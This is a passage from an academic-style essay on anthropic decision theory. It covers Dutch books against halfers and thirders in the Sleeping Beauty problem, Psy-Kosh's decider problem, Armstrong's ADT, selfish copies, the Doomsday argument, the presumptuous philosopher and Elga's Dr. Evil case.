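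A selfish causal halfer still faces no sure loss if we think the Sunday bet should carry over to the duplicates. If Beauty has a betting slip in her pocket when researchers duplicate her, each duplicate might end up with a slip that the bookie will honour in full. Each account then combines a Sunday bet with a waking bet, for a total of −1.5 + 1 = −0.5 on heads and 1.5 − 1 = +0.5 on tails. The bookie can't guarantee a loss with any other set of bets either. A selfish causal halfer accepts a bet only if she would win at least as much on one side of the coin as she would lose on the other. The total of any number of such bets in one account has the same property, so it can't be negative on both sides.

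With these copied slips, it is the selfish thirder who loses money however the coin lands. Halpern's bets leave her with 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 on heads, and with −1.5 + 1 = −0.5 in each account on tails. The bookie can make his offer at every waking without misleading anyone, because the second copy's winnings no longer offset the first's losses. A thirder can answer that copying the slip doubles the loss of 1.5 on tails, and that a Sunday Beauty who cared about the total would have refused such a bet. That is true, but a Beauty who cares about the total is not selfish on behalf of each copy separately.

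The loss in Hitchcock's book returns if the two tails wakings split a single slip. Each then has 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, and the heads waking still has −0.5. But if Beauty on Sunday cared about what each waking would receive, she would compare a loss of 1.5 on heads with a gain of 0.75 on tails and decline the Sunday bet. She accepts only if she counts both halves of the prize. Hitchcock's argument therefore requires winnings that the wakings share and that add up across them. Briggs's proof makes the same assumption when it assigns Beauty N × X.

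Some other bets against halfers depend less on adding winnings across awakenings. In Draper and Pust's book, the bookie waits until Beauty has learned that it is Monday. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, describes how it exploits standard halfers, whose credence in heads rises to 2/3 when they learn the day. Suppose Beauty again bets 1.5 on tails on Sunday. Once she knows it is Monday, she will also accept a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 2 on tails. She loses 0.5 either way, and evidential reasoning doesn't help, because there is only one Monday bet in each world. Beauty places no bet on Tuesday, so the argument only requires adding her winnings and losses from Sunday and Monday.

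A double halfer still gives heads a probability of 1/2 on Monday, so this argument doesn't affect her. Conitzer's own example targets the Halfer Rule, a common generalisation of her view. Under this rule, Beauty discards the worlds that her evidence rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest. In the example, researchers toss two coins and wake Beauty on both days, showing her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday. She doesn't know which coin she is looking at. If she sees heads, the rule eliminates only the world with two tails, and the coins match in one of the remaining three. She therefore gives a match a probability of 1/3, although on Sunday she gave it 1/2. The same happens if she sees tails.

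Conitzer doesn't turn this into a Dutch book, but it is easy to do so. Suppose Beauty bets 1.5 at even odds on Sunday that the coins will match, and each waking holds a full copy of that bet. At each waking, someone who follows the rule and uses causal decision theory accepts a bet that wins 1 if the coins differ and loses 2 if they match. Each account is then down 0.5 whether or not the coins match. There are always two wakings, so it makes no difference whether we add their winnings or average them. These two Dutch books are a better argument against selfish halfers than Hitchcock's, but each works only against one way of extending the credence of 1/2 to new evidence.

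### Double counting and Conitzer's book against evidential reasoners

When the wakings do share an account, an evidential thirder also loses money. Her threshold price for the coupon is 4/5, so she will buy it for 0.75. She gains 0.5 on tails, from two coupons, and loses 0.75 on heads, so her expected gain is 2/3 × 0.5 − 1/3 × 0.75 = 1/12. But if she has also bet 0.625 on heads at even odds on Sunday, she loses 0.125 overall whether the coin lands heads (0.625 − 0.75) or tails (0.5 − 0.625). Briggs gives a Dutch book of the same form.

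This happens because she counts the second tails waking twice, once in her credence and once in her winnings. If she counted it in only one of them, she would expect to lose by buying at 0.75.

Briggs's result suggests that an evidential reasoner can avoid this by being a halfer. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) shows that this doesn't always work. In its example, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

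| | White, then grey | White, then opposite | Black, then opposite | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | white | white | black | black |
| Tuesday | grey | black | white | grey |

Each column has probability 1/4. On Sunday, Beauty can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if the second coin comes up "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if the second coin comes up "opposite". If she accepts every bet and the coin comes up "grey", she gains 22 on Sunday's bet and loses 24 on the single later bet. If it comes up "opposite", she loses 20 on Sunday's bet and gains 9 on each of two later bets. She therefore loses 2 in every column.

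The Sunday bet is worth 21 on average, so she buys it for 20. If she wakes in the white room, she can rule out the last column. Each of the other three contains exactly one white waking, so halfers and thirders both assign each of these three a probability of 1/3, and opposite a probability of 2/3. A causal reasoner values the second bet at 2/3 × 33 = 22 and won't pay 24 for it. An evidential reasoner takes her acceptance as a sign that she also accepts in the black room, so she expects 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 and buys. By symmetry, she also buys in the black room.

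Someone planning on Sunday would expect a policy of buying the second bet to lose 1/2 × 24 − 1/2 × 18 = 3. The evidential reasoner expects a gain because, from the white room, she counts what the black-room bet would win her if the second coin comes up opposite. She doesn't count a loss on that bet because she has ruled out the last column, the only world in which it loses.

Evidential halfers went wrong in the same way with the red and blue rooms. Conitzer explains that, from a causal thirder's point of view, they normally make two mistakes that cancel out, but they make only one of them when Beauty can tell the similar wakings apart.

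The book works only if Beauty's choice in the white room is evidence of what she does in the black room, where her information is different but the situation is otherwise symmetric. Briggs's proof didn't cover this case because it assumed Beauty had the same information at every waking. An evidential reasoner could refuse to draw the inference, but Conitzer thinks this would be unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to a person on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know of a reason the side should matter. We could also stipulate that a brain examination has shown Beauty that the colour of the room doesn't influence her decisions. The book still works if she is only 99 per cent sure that she would choose alike in both rooms.

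This argument is convincing as long as the money is shared. Conitzer describes a version without amnesia, in which two psychological twins called White and Black sleep in separate rooms. White wakes whenever the original Beauty would have woken in the white room, and Black does the same for the black room. They bet from a joint account whose value both want to maximise, and they are certain to lose 2 if they are evidential reasoners.

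Conitzer considers whether a sure loss to two agents shows that they are irrational. Rational players in a prisoner's dilemma can end up with an outcome that they all like less than another, but he points out that those players have different preferences, whereas White and Black want the same thing. If White and Black had separate accounts and each cared only about their own, White would expect 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 from the second bet and decline it, even though she is certain that Black will do as she does. Bovens and Rabinowicz connect the Sleeping Beauty debate with another group loss, a Dutch book against three rational players who receive white and black hats at random.

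### Psy-Kosh's problem

The clearest case of double counting comes from Psy-Kosh, a user of the online forum LessWrong. It involves no copies or amnesia, and nobody disputes the probabilities. A coordinator tosses a fair coin in front of ten people but hides the result from them. On heads she picks one of them at random as a "decider", and on tails she picks nine. Each decider learns only that they are a decider, and says "yea" or "nay". If the answer is "yea", a charity receives $1,000 on tails and $100 on heads. If it is "nay", the charity receives $700 either way. All ten people want the charity to get as much as possible.

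Before the toss, a policy of saying "yea" is worth 1/2 × 1,000 + 1/2 × 100 = $550, so "nay" is better at $700. If you then learn that you are a decider, which was nine times as likely on tails as on heads, your credence in tails should rise to 0.9. "Yea" now seems to be worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910, while "nay" is still worth $700. Every decider would reason the same way however the coin landed, so the group would abandon the plan they all thought best before the toss.

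A halfer can't avoid this by keeping her credence at 1/2, because ten ordinary people existed before the toss and being chosen is ordinary evidence about the coin. The mistake must be in how the decider values her answer. Her credence in tails is 0.9 because there are nine deciders if the coin lands tails, but she then credits her own "yea" with the whole $1,000, even though all nine produce it together.

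One remedy is to divide the responsibility. If each of nine deciders claims only a ninth of the donation, "yea" is worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110 and "nay" is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140. These are the original figures of $550 and $700 divided by five, so the decider's choice matches the plan again.

A causal decider asks what her own answer would change, which depends on what happens if the deciders disagree. Suppose the charity then gets nothing. If she expects any other deciders to say "yea", her own "yea" is worth $910, and "nay" is worth only 0.1 × 700 = $70, because on tails the deciders would disagree. If she expects them to say "nay", "nay" is worth $700 and "yea" is worth 0.1 × 100 = $10. She therefore does best by matching the others' answer. If she is sure that the others will all give the same answer, she says "yea" when she thinks the chance of that answer being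 "yea" is above about 45 per cent. Causal deciders can therefore keep to the best plan, but they can also stay on the worse one, since nobody can improve the result by switching alone.

The causal verdict is clear if each decider's answer instead controls a ninth of the donation on tails. Switching from "nay" to "yea" then adds $300/9 on tails and removes $600 on heads, so its expected effect is 0.9 × 300/9 − 0.1 × 600 = −$30. A causal decider therefore says "nay" whatever the others do, because the payment rule already divides responsibility for the donation among them.

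The selfish variant comes from Manfred, a commenter on Stuart_Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011). The amounts are the same, but each decider receives the money for her own answer, and non-deciders receive nothing. Before the toss, each person has a 1/2 × 1/10 chance of being the decider on heads and a 1/2 × 9/10 chance of being a decider on tails. "Yea" is worth 0.05 × 100 + 0.45 × 1,000 = $455 to her, and "nay" is worth 0.5 × 700 = $350. Once she knows she is a decider, the values double to $910 and $700, because her chance of becoming one was 1/2. "Yea" is better both before and after she learns this.

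So a selfish person can safely act on her updated credence, while the charity's supporters go wrong if they update and then each take credit for the whole donation. They go wrong because, in Psy-Kosh's version, the deciders share a single donation that doesn't grow with their number. If the charity instead received a separate payment for every decider's answer, on tails it would get $9,000 from "yea" and $6,300 from "nay", and before the toss "yea" would be worth $4,550 against $3,500. A decider could then safely rely on her credence of 0.9 and the value of her own payment. For the thirder's way of betting to succeed, the deciders' payoffs must therefore add up as well as be shared.

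### When wakings share an account

A thirder can reply that Sleeping Beauty meets both conditions. Beauty has one body and one bank balance, and on Wednesday she will leave the laboratory with whatever she has won or lost at all her wakings. If she loses 1 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday, she is 2 poorer. A waking Beauty who ignored this would be neglecting her own finances. Separate accounts for Monday and Tuesday are artificial, and an argument about what she should believe may reasonably start from the normal case of a single account.

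This is a good defence of Hitchcock's argument as he presented it, at least against causal halfers. It holds for any prize that accumulates and that the later person will own. A joint account like White and Black's can extend it to different people who care about the same total.

The betting case for thirders stops applying when the winnings don't last. In Armstrong's post, Beauty takes her winnings as chocolate and eats it straight away. Even though she has one body and one life, her winnings don't accumulate if she values only the memory of pleasure. The drug leaves her with a single memory, so two treats on tails are worth no more to her than one.

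The betting argument also does not extend to the incubator case, where the two people created on tails have no Sunday behind them and no Wednesday on which to pool their money. A bookie could still make a guaranteed profit by selling each person created an even bet of 1 on heads and selling the Sunday bet to somebody else. He would collect 0.5 whichever way the coin fell, although each customer had taken a bet that was fair by their own credences. Ordinary bookmakers also profit by balancing one customer's bets against another's, and nobody infers from this that each customer's credences are wrong.

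## Anthropic decision theory: fixing values instead of probabilities

Armstrong works out what the people in the incubator should buy without settling what they should believe. In his anthropic decision theory (ADT), an agent finds all the decisions linked to her own and chooses the option with the highest expected utility, as if she controlled all those decisions at once. She calculates expected utility using only her values and the ordinary probabilities of the different worlds. A fair coin has a 1/2 chance of landing tails, however many people are created if it does.

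He doesn't think repeating the experiment would tell us the right credence, because the result depends on whether we count people or runs. Suppose we run the incubator a million times and everyone it creates guesses tails. About two-thirds of the guesses are right, as a thirder would expect. But the guesses are right in only about half the runs, as a halfer would expect.

Armstrong also doubts that the difference between the two credences matters, since a thirder and a halfer can make all the same choices if they take different shares of responsibility for what the copies do. In the 2011 version of his paper, he imagines one shouting "Vive le Roi!" and the other "Vive la Revolution!" while they agree on every decision. Philosophers dispute whether an agent's values can replace her credences in this way, but we can work out the theory's decisions without settling that.

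Take the coupon again, at a price of x, and suppose that tails has probability q and creates n copies while heads creates one. An agent who cares about the copies' total winnings, or about a cause that receives them, gains n(1 − x) on tails and loses x on heads. She breaks even when qn(1 − x) = (1 − q)x, so her threshold price is

nq / (nq + 1 − q).

With a fair coin and two copies, this is 2/3. An agent who cares about the copies' average winnings gains 1 − x on tails, so n drops out and her threshold price is q, or 1/2 for a fair coin. The total altruist and the agent with an impersonal goal therefore bet like thirders and the average altruist bets like a halfer, all without assigning a probability to being one copy rather than another.

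These are also the best prices to fix before the toss. ADT finds the best plan in some cases where the causal thirder or the evidential halfer can miss it. In Conitzer's three-day game, an ADT agent who can't randomise treats her three presses as one choice and presses Left. In his game with red and blue rooms, an ADT agent who treats the two rooms' decisions as linked also presses Left. After seeing red walls, she still counts what the same button would earn in the blue room on tails, unlike the evidential halfer.

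In a comment on one of his 2011 posts, Armstrong notes that the theory reduces to a version of updateless decision theory when a problem involves no copies. An updateless agent follows the policy she would have chosen before receiving any evidence, so in Psy-Kosh's problem she sticks with "nay".

### Three principles

Armstrong derives these decisions from three principles, which grew out of axioms he posted on LessWrong in 2011 under the name Stuart_Armstrong.

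**Anthropic diachronic consistency** requires that if an agent exists before the copying and her later copies all want what she wants, they decide as she would have wanted. *Anthropic Decision Theory III*, one of the 2011 posts, proposes the test that the earlier agent should never give up anything of value to change what the later one does. An evidential thirder who cares about the total fails this test. She buys the coupon at 3/4, which lowers the expected total by 1/8, so on Sunday she would pay up to 1/8 to stop herself. Anyone who can predict this change of mind can make money from it.

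A reader of the post objected that Beauty has information on waking that she lacked on Sunday, and might sensibly choose differently because of it. Armstrong replied that the principle should apply to conditional decisions, which are rules that assign an action to each piece of information. On Sunday, Beauty can want her later self to do one thing if she sees heads and another if she sees tails. Her rule can also include waking itself, which a thirder may count as evidence about the coin. On Sunday, she wants to follow the rule "If you wake, buy" at any price below 2/3.

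The axiom of **irrelevant outside details** extends the result to the incubator, where nobody exists beforehand to make a plan. Under it, agents should decide the same way in two problems that differ only in something outside the decision, such as an onlooker who affects nothing. We can then add an imaginary planner and apply consistency. Armstrong admitted in 2011 that some readers might find this axiom too strong, since the dispute is about adding and removing copies. He offered another that he considered equivalent, under which identical agents with the same preferences decide as a single agent who controls them all.

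The imaginary planner is irrelevant to an average altruist's decision only if the altruist leaves the planner out of the population whose welfare she averages. Including the planner raises the altruist's threshold price from 1/2 to 4/7.

The principle of **irrelevant inside details** is for selfish copies, who want different things and so can't simply carry out a shared plan. If two problems have the same possible worlds, with the same probabilities and the same number of agents in each, and every linked decision gives the agents the same utility in both problems, then the agents should make the same choice in both, whatever the reason for those utilities. So a selfish agent should do what an altruist with matching payoffs would do.

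| Whose price | Principles needed |
|---|---|
| Beauty with an impersonal goal or copy-altruism | Consistency |
| People in the incubator with the same preferences | Consistency and outside details |
| Selfish copies | Inside details as well |

### Averages that include outsiders

Some average altruists care about everyone, including people who have nothing to do with the experiment. Suppose there are Ω such outsiders, who buy no coupons. On heads Beauty divides a loss of x among 1 + Ω people, and on tails she divides a gain of 2(1 − x) among 2 + Ω. She is indifferent when

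2(1 − x) / (2 + Ω) = x / (1 + Ω),

which gives a threshold price of

x = (2 + 2Ω) / (4 + 3Ω).

This is 1/2 with no outsiders, 4/7 with one, and about 0.664 with a hundred. It approaches 2/3 as the population grows. An extra copy hardly changes the size of a large population, so two people's gains raise the average almost twice as much as one person's.

A halfer gets the same formula by choosing a wider reference class. If she reasons as though she were picked at random from all the copies and outsiders in her world, her chance of being a Beauty is 1/(1 + Ω) on heads and 2/(2 + Ω) on tails. After learning that she is one, her credence in tails is (2 + 2Ω)/(4 + 3Ω). As she includes more outsiders, her bets move closer to a thirder's.

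Armstrong regards this as a known problem for SSA, because the answer depends on the reference class and the theory doesn't specify which class to use. The average altruist instead has to decide whose welfare she cares about, and she can consult her own values to do so. A copy-altruist leaves outsiders out and pays 1/2 however many there are. It is still strange that a coupon is worth more to someone because more strangers live elsewhere, but anyone who wants to maximise average welfare has to accept that, whether or not she follows ADT.

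### When agents may treat their decisions as linked

Armstrong counts two agents' decisions as linked only if the agents can prove that they will decide alike, even when they use that proof in making the decision. Sleeping Beauty and a stranger in the street would both pick up a twenty-pound note, but he calls this a coincidence. If Beauty left the note, her copy would leave it too, but the stranger would still pick it up.

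The last condition excludes some agents who are nearly identical. Suppose two computer programs differ only in that one contains an instruction to assume that their outputs match. Without that instruction, they would give the same output, but the program that contains it may act on the assumption and do something the other doesn't. If both contain the instruction, both can safely follow it.

Agents with somewhat different preferences can also be linked. In Armstrong's 2011 example, the two people on tails serve the same impersonal cause, but one dislikes trading and suffers a penalty worth 5 pence if she buys. The table gives each person's expected gain from buying a coupon.

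| Price and assumption | Ordinary agent | Agent who dislikes trading |
|---|---|---|
| 60p, no link | −10p | −15p |
| 60p, linked | +10p | +5p |
| 66p, linked | +1p | −4p |

Armstrong's agents accept a link between their decisions only if it is self-confirming, meaning that agents who all believed in it would make decisions that are linked in that way. At 60p, both agents buy if they assume a link, so the assumption comes true. At 66p, the same assumption would lead one to buy and the other to refuse, so it would be false. They should then drop the assumption, in which case both refuse.

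The later version of the paper considers agents who may each value the coupon at an extra 5 pence. If they believed they were linked, both kinds of agent would buy below 2/3 of a pound, and both would refuse at more than 5 pence above that. At prices in between, agents who value the coupon more would buy and the others would refuse, so they can't all assume that everyone decides alike. Armstrong would like to extend the theory to these prices but doesn't say how. Different links suit different agents, and he leaves open whether they should choose a link before or after learning how much they value the coupon.

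### The causal reasoner's objection

A causal reasoner may object that ADT assumes evidential reasoning from the start. Beauty causes only her own purchase, so if she acts as though she also caused her copy's, she counts money that her own purchase didn't raise.

In 2011, Armstrong tried to avoid this debate by describing the agents as deterministic programs that know their own code. Identical programs with the same input give the same output, so a program that assumes this is correct. Two such programs could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

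This doesn't really answer the objection, because a causal reasoner can agree that her copy will do what she does and still treat the copy's act as fixed when she decides.

Armstrong gives a better reply in a footnote to the later version, where he points out that causal decision theory also has a self-confirming linking. At 60p in the example above, the agents all refuse if they believe they are independent and all buy if they believe they are linked. Either belief is consistent with the behaviour it produces, but both agents do better if they believe they are linked. Armstrong thinks that in many situations some linking leaves every agent strictly better off than the causal one does. He adds that the agents might favour different linkings and would then have to negotiate, but he sets that problem aside.

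This is a good argument for building agents that use links. A causalist can accept it and still say, as she does about Newcomb's problem, that being the kind of agent who chooses irrationally is sometimes an advantage.

The objection matters less for an altruistic Beauty who exists on Sunday. If she can adopt a plan and keep to it, she causes both purchases herself, so even a causal planner would choose the same prices as ADT. People in the incubator have no such planner, so they would have to be persuaded that an imaginary one should guide them. The dispute doesn't affect selfish agents who buy coupons, because they don't care whether their copies buy.

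### Selfish copies and Manfred's objection

If all the copies buy the coupon, a selfish copy and an average copy-altruist get the same payoffs in each world. In *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, Armstrong saw no difference between the two that was relevant to decision theory. He concluded that selfish agents should pay up to 1/2 for the coupon, so in the 2011 version of the theory they bet like halfers.

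In the 2011 paper, he also suggests modelling a selfish Beauty as an equal mixture of a selfless Beauty and an "Anti-Beauty", whose two copies on tails hate each other, so that their gains cancel out. The selfish Beauty's gain on tails is then halfway between the selfless Beauty's 2(1 − x) and the Anti-Beauty's 0, which is 1 − x, so she again breaks even at 1/2.

Manfred, who devised the selfish version of Psy-Kosh's problem, doubted that selfish agents and average altruists had to agree. He first pointed out that selfish deciders prefer "yea" while people who want to help the charity prefer "nay". Armstrong replied that the charity's supporters have an impersonal goal. An average altruist who divides the deciders' own winnings among all ten people values "yea" at 1/2 × (100 + 9 × 1,000)/10 = $455 and "nay" at $350, the same as a selfish decider does.

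Manfred then found a better counterexample. Suppose we toss a second coin and create people as follows.

| First coin | Second coin | People created |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 1 |
| Heads | Tails | 0 |
| Tails | Heads | 1 |
| Tails | Tails | 1 |

As in the incubator, there is one possible person on heads for every two on tails, all three are equally likely to exist, and each would win or lose the same amount. But the two tails people now live in different worlds. An average altruist gives each of those worlds a probability of 1/4, so she breaks even when 1/4 × x = 1/2 × (1 − x), and her threshold price is 2/3. Moving the two people into separate worlds has raised the threshold from 1/2, although it changes nothing that agents were supposed to compare under the original axiom.

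Armstrong replied that if you average welfare within a world, it matters a great deal who else is in it. Manfred agreed, but said this was his point, because it wasn't in the axiom. Armstrong then amended the axiom to require that the two problems have the same possible worlds, with the same number of people in each.

The amendment deals with the two coins, but not with Manfred's more general complaint that the axiom doesn't determine how agents weight different worlds. In the original incubator, the average payoff from buying is −x on heads and 1 − x on tails. One agent might weight the two worlds equally and value buying at (1 − 2x)/2. Another might count the tails world twice because it contains two people, and value buying at (2 − 3x)/2. Given the same setup and payoffs, the first agent stops buying at x = 1/2 and the second at x = 2/3.

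ADT rules out the second agent's method, since it weights worlds only by their ordinary probabilities. That is reasonable for an altruist, who can decide for herself whether to add up people's welfare or average it. It is harder to justify for a selfish agent. A thirder will say that a world with two copies gives her two ways to be there, and should therefore count for more. We can't reject this merely by pointing out that selfish agents and average altruists have the same payoffs in each world, because the question is how much each world should count. (Wei Dai pressed Armstrong with further counterexamples about what selfish agents should do when they learn more about where they are.)

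### Physical and psychological selfishness

In the post *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, a user called Beluga argues for 2/3 without using self-locating credences. A gnome sits in each of the two rooms from the start. On tails a human appears in each room, and on heads in only one. A gnome who sees a human can rule out half of the heads cases and none of the tails cases, so by ordinary reasoning it gives tails a probability of 2/3. If it wants its human to make money, it will recommend paying up to 2/3 for the coupon. Beluga sees no reason for a selfish human to ignore this advice.

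The later version of Armstrong's paper gives selfish agents two possible prices. He names the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Both exist on tails, but only one exists on heads, with equal probability of being either. The two kinds of selfish Beauty differ in how they value the world where only Snow White exists.

| World | Probability | Gain to a physically selfish Beauty | Gain to a psychologically selfish Beauty |
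|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |

If Beauty is physically selfish, she cares only about one particular body, so she doesn't count Snow White's losses as her own when that body doesn't exist. Buying is worth −x/4 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2 − 3x/4, and she pays up to 2/3. If she is psychologically selfish, she identifies with whoever has her mind, so she does count Snow White's losses as her own when Snow White exists in her place. Buying is then worth −x/4 − x/4 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2 − x, and she pays up to 1/2.

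The gnome's advice therefore suits a physically selfish human. Buying is worth nothing for a gnome who never sees a human, just as it is for Beauty when only Snow White exists. In Manfred's example, the world with nobody in it has the same role and the same probability of 1/4.

This improves on the 2011 version, which left out the question of what a selfish agent thinks about worlds without her. But the two kinds of selfishness differ only about worlds where Beauty is absent, or where it is unclear whether she is, and most people who call themselves selfish have never had to form a preference about such worlds.

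Psychological selfishness also involves an awkward combination of attitudes. Beauty must count Snow White's loss as her own on heads, when Snow White exists instead of her, but ignore Snow White's gain on tails, when they both exist. If she also counted that gain, her total gain on tails would be 2(1 − x) and her threshold price would be 2/3 again. Someone could have these attitudes, though Armstrong thinks selfishness towards one's copies is unstable.

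### The Doomsday argument's two coupons

The Doomsday argument, which Armstrong credits to Carter and McCrea (1983), uses SSA to predict that humanity will probably die out sooner than other evidence suggests. In simplified form, we are more likely to find ourselves among the people alive so far if they make up a large share of everyone who will ever live. We know roughly how many people have already lived, so a small total population across all time means few are still to come. Thirders can avoid this conclusion because they also favour worlds with more people, and the two effects cancel out.

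ADT agents don't need to estimate how likely they are to be alive early in history. In 2011, Armstrong could find a version of the Doomsday argument for them only by imagining people who were selfish towards their own generation but selfless about humanity's survival. He later built a simpler version from two coupons. Suppose event X has probability p and would ensure humanity's survival. If X happens, L people will live in total, and otherwise only a smaller number S. Another event Y also has probability p but is unrelated to survival. An agent who cares about average welfare must choose between a coupon that pays £1 if X happens and one that pays £1 if Y happens.

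The coupon on X pays only in the large population, so its expected value is p/L. The coupon on Y may pay in either population, so its expected value is

p × [p/L + (1 − p)/S].

This is more than p/L because S is smaller than L, so the agent picks Y. If p is 1/2 and survival would make the population a thousand times larger, she values the coupon on Y about 500 times as highly as the one on X. She gives X and Y the same probability, but prefers to win in a small population because a pound raises its average more. An observer might mistake this preference for a belief that humanity will die out. An agent who cared about the total would be indifferent between the coupons.

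The example depends on a single person receiving the coupon. If everyone who ever lived received one, the average gain would be £1 whenever the coupons paid, and both coupons would be worth p. Someone who cares about average welfare therefore favours Y only when the total prize stays fixed as the population grows.

In a related puzzle of Bostrom's, Adam and Eve will have either no descendants or trillions of trillions. A halfer who includes all humans in her reference class would think it extremely unlikely that she is one of the first two people out of so many, so she would conclude that the couple will almost certainly have no children. Armstrong supposed in 2011 that Adam and Eve are selfish, have an even chance of a successful pregnancy, and can hold a coupon that pays them £1 if they have no descendants or one that pays them £1 if they do. If they have always known who they are, their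 decisions aren't linked with anyone else's, so they value the two coupons equally.

Their answer changes if everyone is born rational but ignorant of their place in history. Each newborn would then reason that the coupon that pays if Adam and Eve are childless is worth £1 to her in that world of two people. She would value the other coupon at almost nothing, because it pays in a world with trillions of trillions of people, where she is almost certainly neither Adam nor Eve. If these newborns can commit in advance, Adam and Eve will later trade as though they were sure to be childless. Armstrong was uncertain whether selfish agents should keep such commitments after learning who they are, especially if nobody could exploit a change of mind.

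### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom uses another story against SIA. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities down to two universes, one with a trillion observers and one with a trillion trillion trillion, and their theories favour neither. They are about to run an experiment to find out which is real when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary. He says that SIA makes the larger universe a trillion trillion times as likely, and that he will bet at those odds even against strong experimental evidence.

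Armstrong supposes that there is one presumptuous philosopher in the small universe and a trillion trillion in the large one, because a larger number of other observers would not be enough to support the philosopher's argument. If each universe contained exactly one such philosopher, he would be a trillion trillion times as likely to exist in the larger one, but a given observer there would be a trillion trillion times less likely to be him, so the two factors would cancel.

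If these philosophers want to maximise total welfare, they should accept the extreme odds under ADT. They will all make the same bet, so the total winnings are a trillion trillion times as great in the large universe. Armstrong considers this no more counterintuitive than other cases of maximising expected utility with tiny probabilities and huge stakes. If they are selfish, each cares only about their own win or loss and bets at even odds. If some are selfish and others altruistic, their decisions aren't linked, because they would choose differently even if they all believed their decisions were linked.

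This explains why an altruist might bet heavily on the large universe without being almost certain that it exists. But he still does much of what made the philosopher look foolish. If the experiment favours the small universe and is wrong only once in a million times, the altruist divides his odds by about a million and will still bet on the large universe at a million trillion to one. His concern for his copies therefore only partly answers the objection that the philosopher should pay more attention to the physicists.

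The even odds for selfish philosophers are less secure, because in this discussion Armstrong still treats selfish agents as he did in 2011. His section on Doomsday is more careful and attributes halfer-like behaviour to psychologically selfish agents. Suppose instead that the philosopher is physically selfish, and that the one philosopher in the small universe is equally likely to be any of the N who would exist in the large one. He then has a 1/N chance of existing if the universe is small and is certain to exist if it is large. A coupon that pays £1 if the universe is large is worth

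1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × (1/N) × x

to him, and he buys it at any price up to N/(N + 1). When N is a trillion trillion, he bets at a trillion trillion to one, exactly as Bostrom's philosopher does, and he does it entirely for his own benefit.

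## The case that selfish agents still need self-locating credences

If the coin has landed tails and both copies buy Armstrong's coupon, each gains 1 − x, so a selfish copy can work out her gain without knowing which copy she is. She can't do this when the same choice helps one copy and hurts the other. She then has to weigh one copy's gain against the other's loss, and since she cares only about herself, the obvious weights are her credences about which copy she is. Some philosophers conclude that a selfish agent needs such credences, even if an altruist doesn't.

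### Dr. Evil's choice

The best-known case of this kind comes from Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon and plans to destroy the Earth. He gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading ones, saying that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading this message. If Dup goes through the motions of surrendering within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

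Dr. Evil doesn't care about duplicates and nobody can reach him in his battlestation, so before the message came, he might have planned to ignore any threat to make Dup suffer. Elga thinks this reasoning fails once Dr. Evil has read the message, because he can no longer be certain that he is Dr. Evil when Dup also remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind.

Let p be his credence that he is Dup, L the loss he would suffer from torture, and s the loss he would suffer from surrendering if he really is Dr. Evil. If he is selfish, his expected loss is pL from refusing and (1 − p)s from surrendering, so he surrenders when pL > (1 − p)s. Causal and evidential reasoning lead him to the same choice because he doesn't care what the other copy does.

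A copy-altruist might surrender even if he were sure he was the original. Suppose he gives Dup's suffering weight w. If he reasons evidentially, he takes his own surrender as a sign that Dup is surrendering too, so he surrenders when wL > s. If he reasons causally, he refuses, because nothing he does on the moon can help Dup.

| Agent | Surrenders when |
|---|---|
| Selfish, with credence p of being Dup | pL > (1 − p)s |
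| Selfish, sure of being the original | never |
| Evidential copy-altruist, sure of being the original | wL > s |
| Causal copy-altruist, sure of being the original | never |

With p = 1/2 and w = 1, the selfish agent and the evidential altruist both surrender when L > s. The selfish agent surrenders because he fears for himself, and the altruist because he fears for Dup.

Anthropic decision theory has no obvious way to derive the selfish agent's condition. The case has only one possible world, which contains both men. If they both surrender, Dr. Evil loses s and Dup avoids L. An altruist can add or average these results, but a selfish agent wants to know which is his. Armstrong's principle of irrelevant inside details doesn't help, because it compares selfish agents with altruists who get the same payoffs. No altruist who shares his copy's goals gets −s in one room and +L in the other.

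A defender of the theory could reply that Dr. Evil should have planned ahead, since if he had foreseen the message, he would have wanted to bind himself to refuse. But Dup would then remember making the same resolution and be tortured for keeping it, even though Dr. Evil cared nothing for him when he made it. Anyone reading the message would have to wonder whether he was the person the plan was meant to benefit.

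### The argument for even credences

Elga argues that p should be exactly 1/2. He defends a principle of indifference, under which you should give equal credence to being any of the people in your world whose situations you can't tell apart from your own. The principle doesn't apply across possible worlds, so it doesn't commit you to even odds that you are a brain in a vat. Halfers and thirders can both accept it, since both divide their credence in a world evenly among the copies in it.

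In Elga's argument, researchers toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads while a man called Al is asleep, then duplicate him however it lands. Al and the duplicate wake in the same state of mind. Elga makes three claims about Al's credence in heads.

1. When he wakes, it should be 10 per cent.
2. If he learned that he was Al, it should still be 10 per cent, because the coin had no effect on the duplication.
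3. If he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, it should again be 10 per cent.

Claims 2 and 3 each compare "heads and Al" with a different tails possibility and give the same result, so the two tails possibilities must have equal credence. By claim 1 they add up to 90 per cent, so each is 45 per cent. Claim 2 then makes "heads and Al" 5 per cent, which leaves 5 per cent for "heads and duplicate". Al's total credence that he is Al is therefore 50 per cent.

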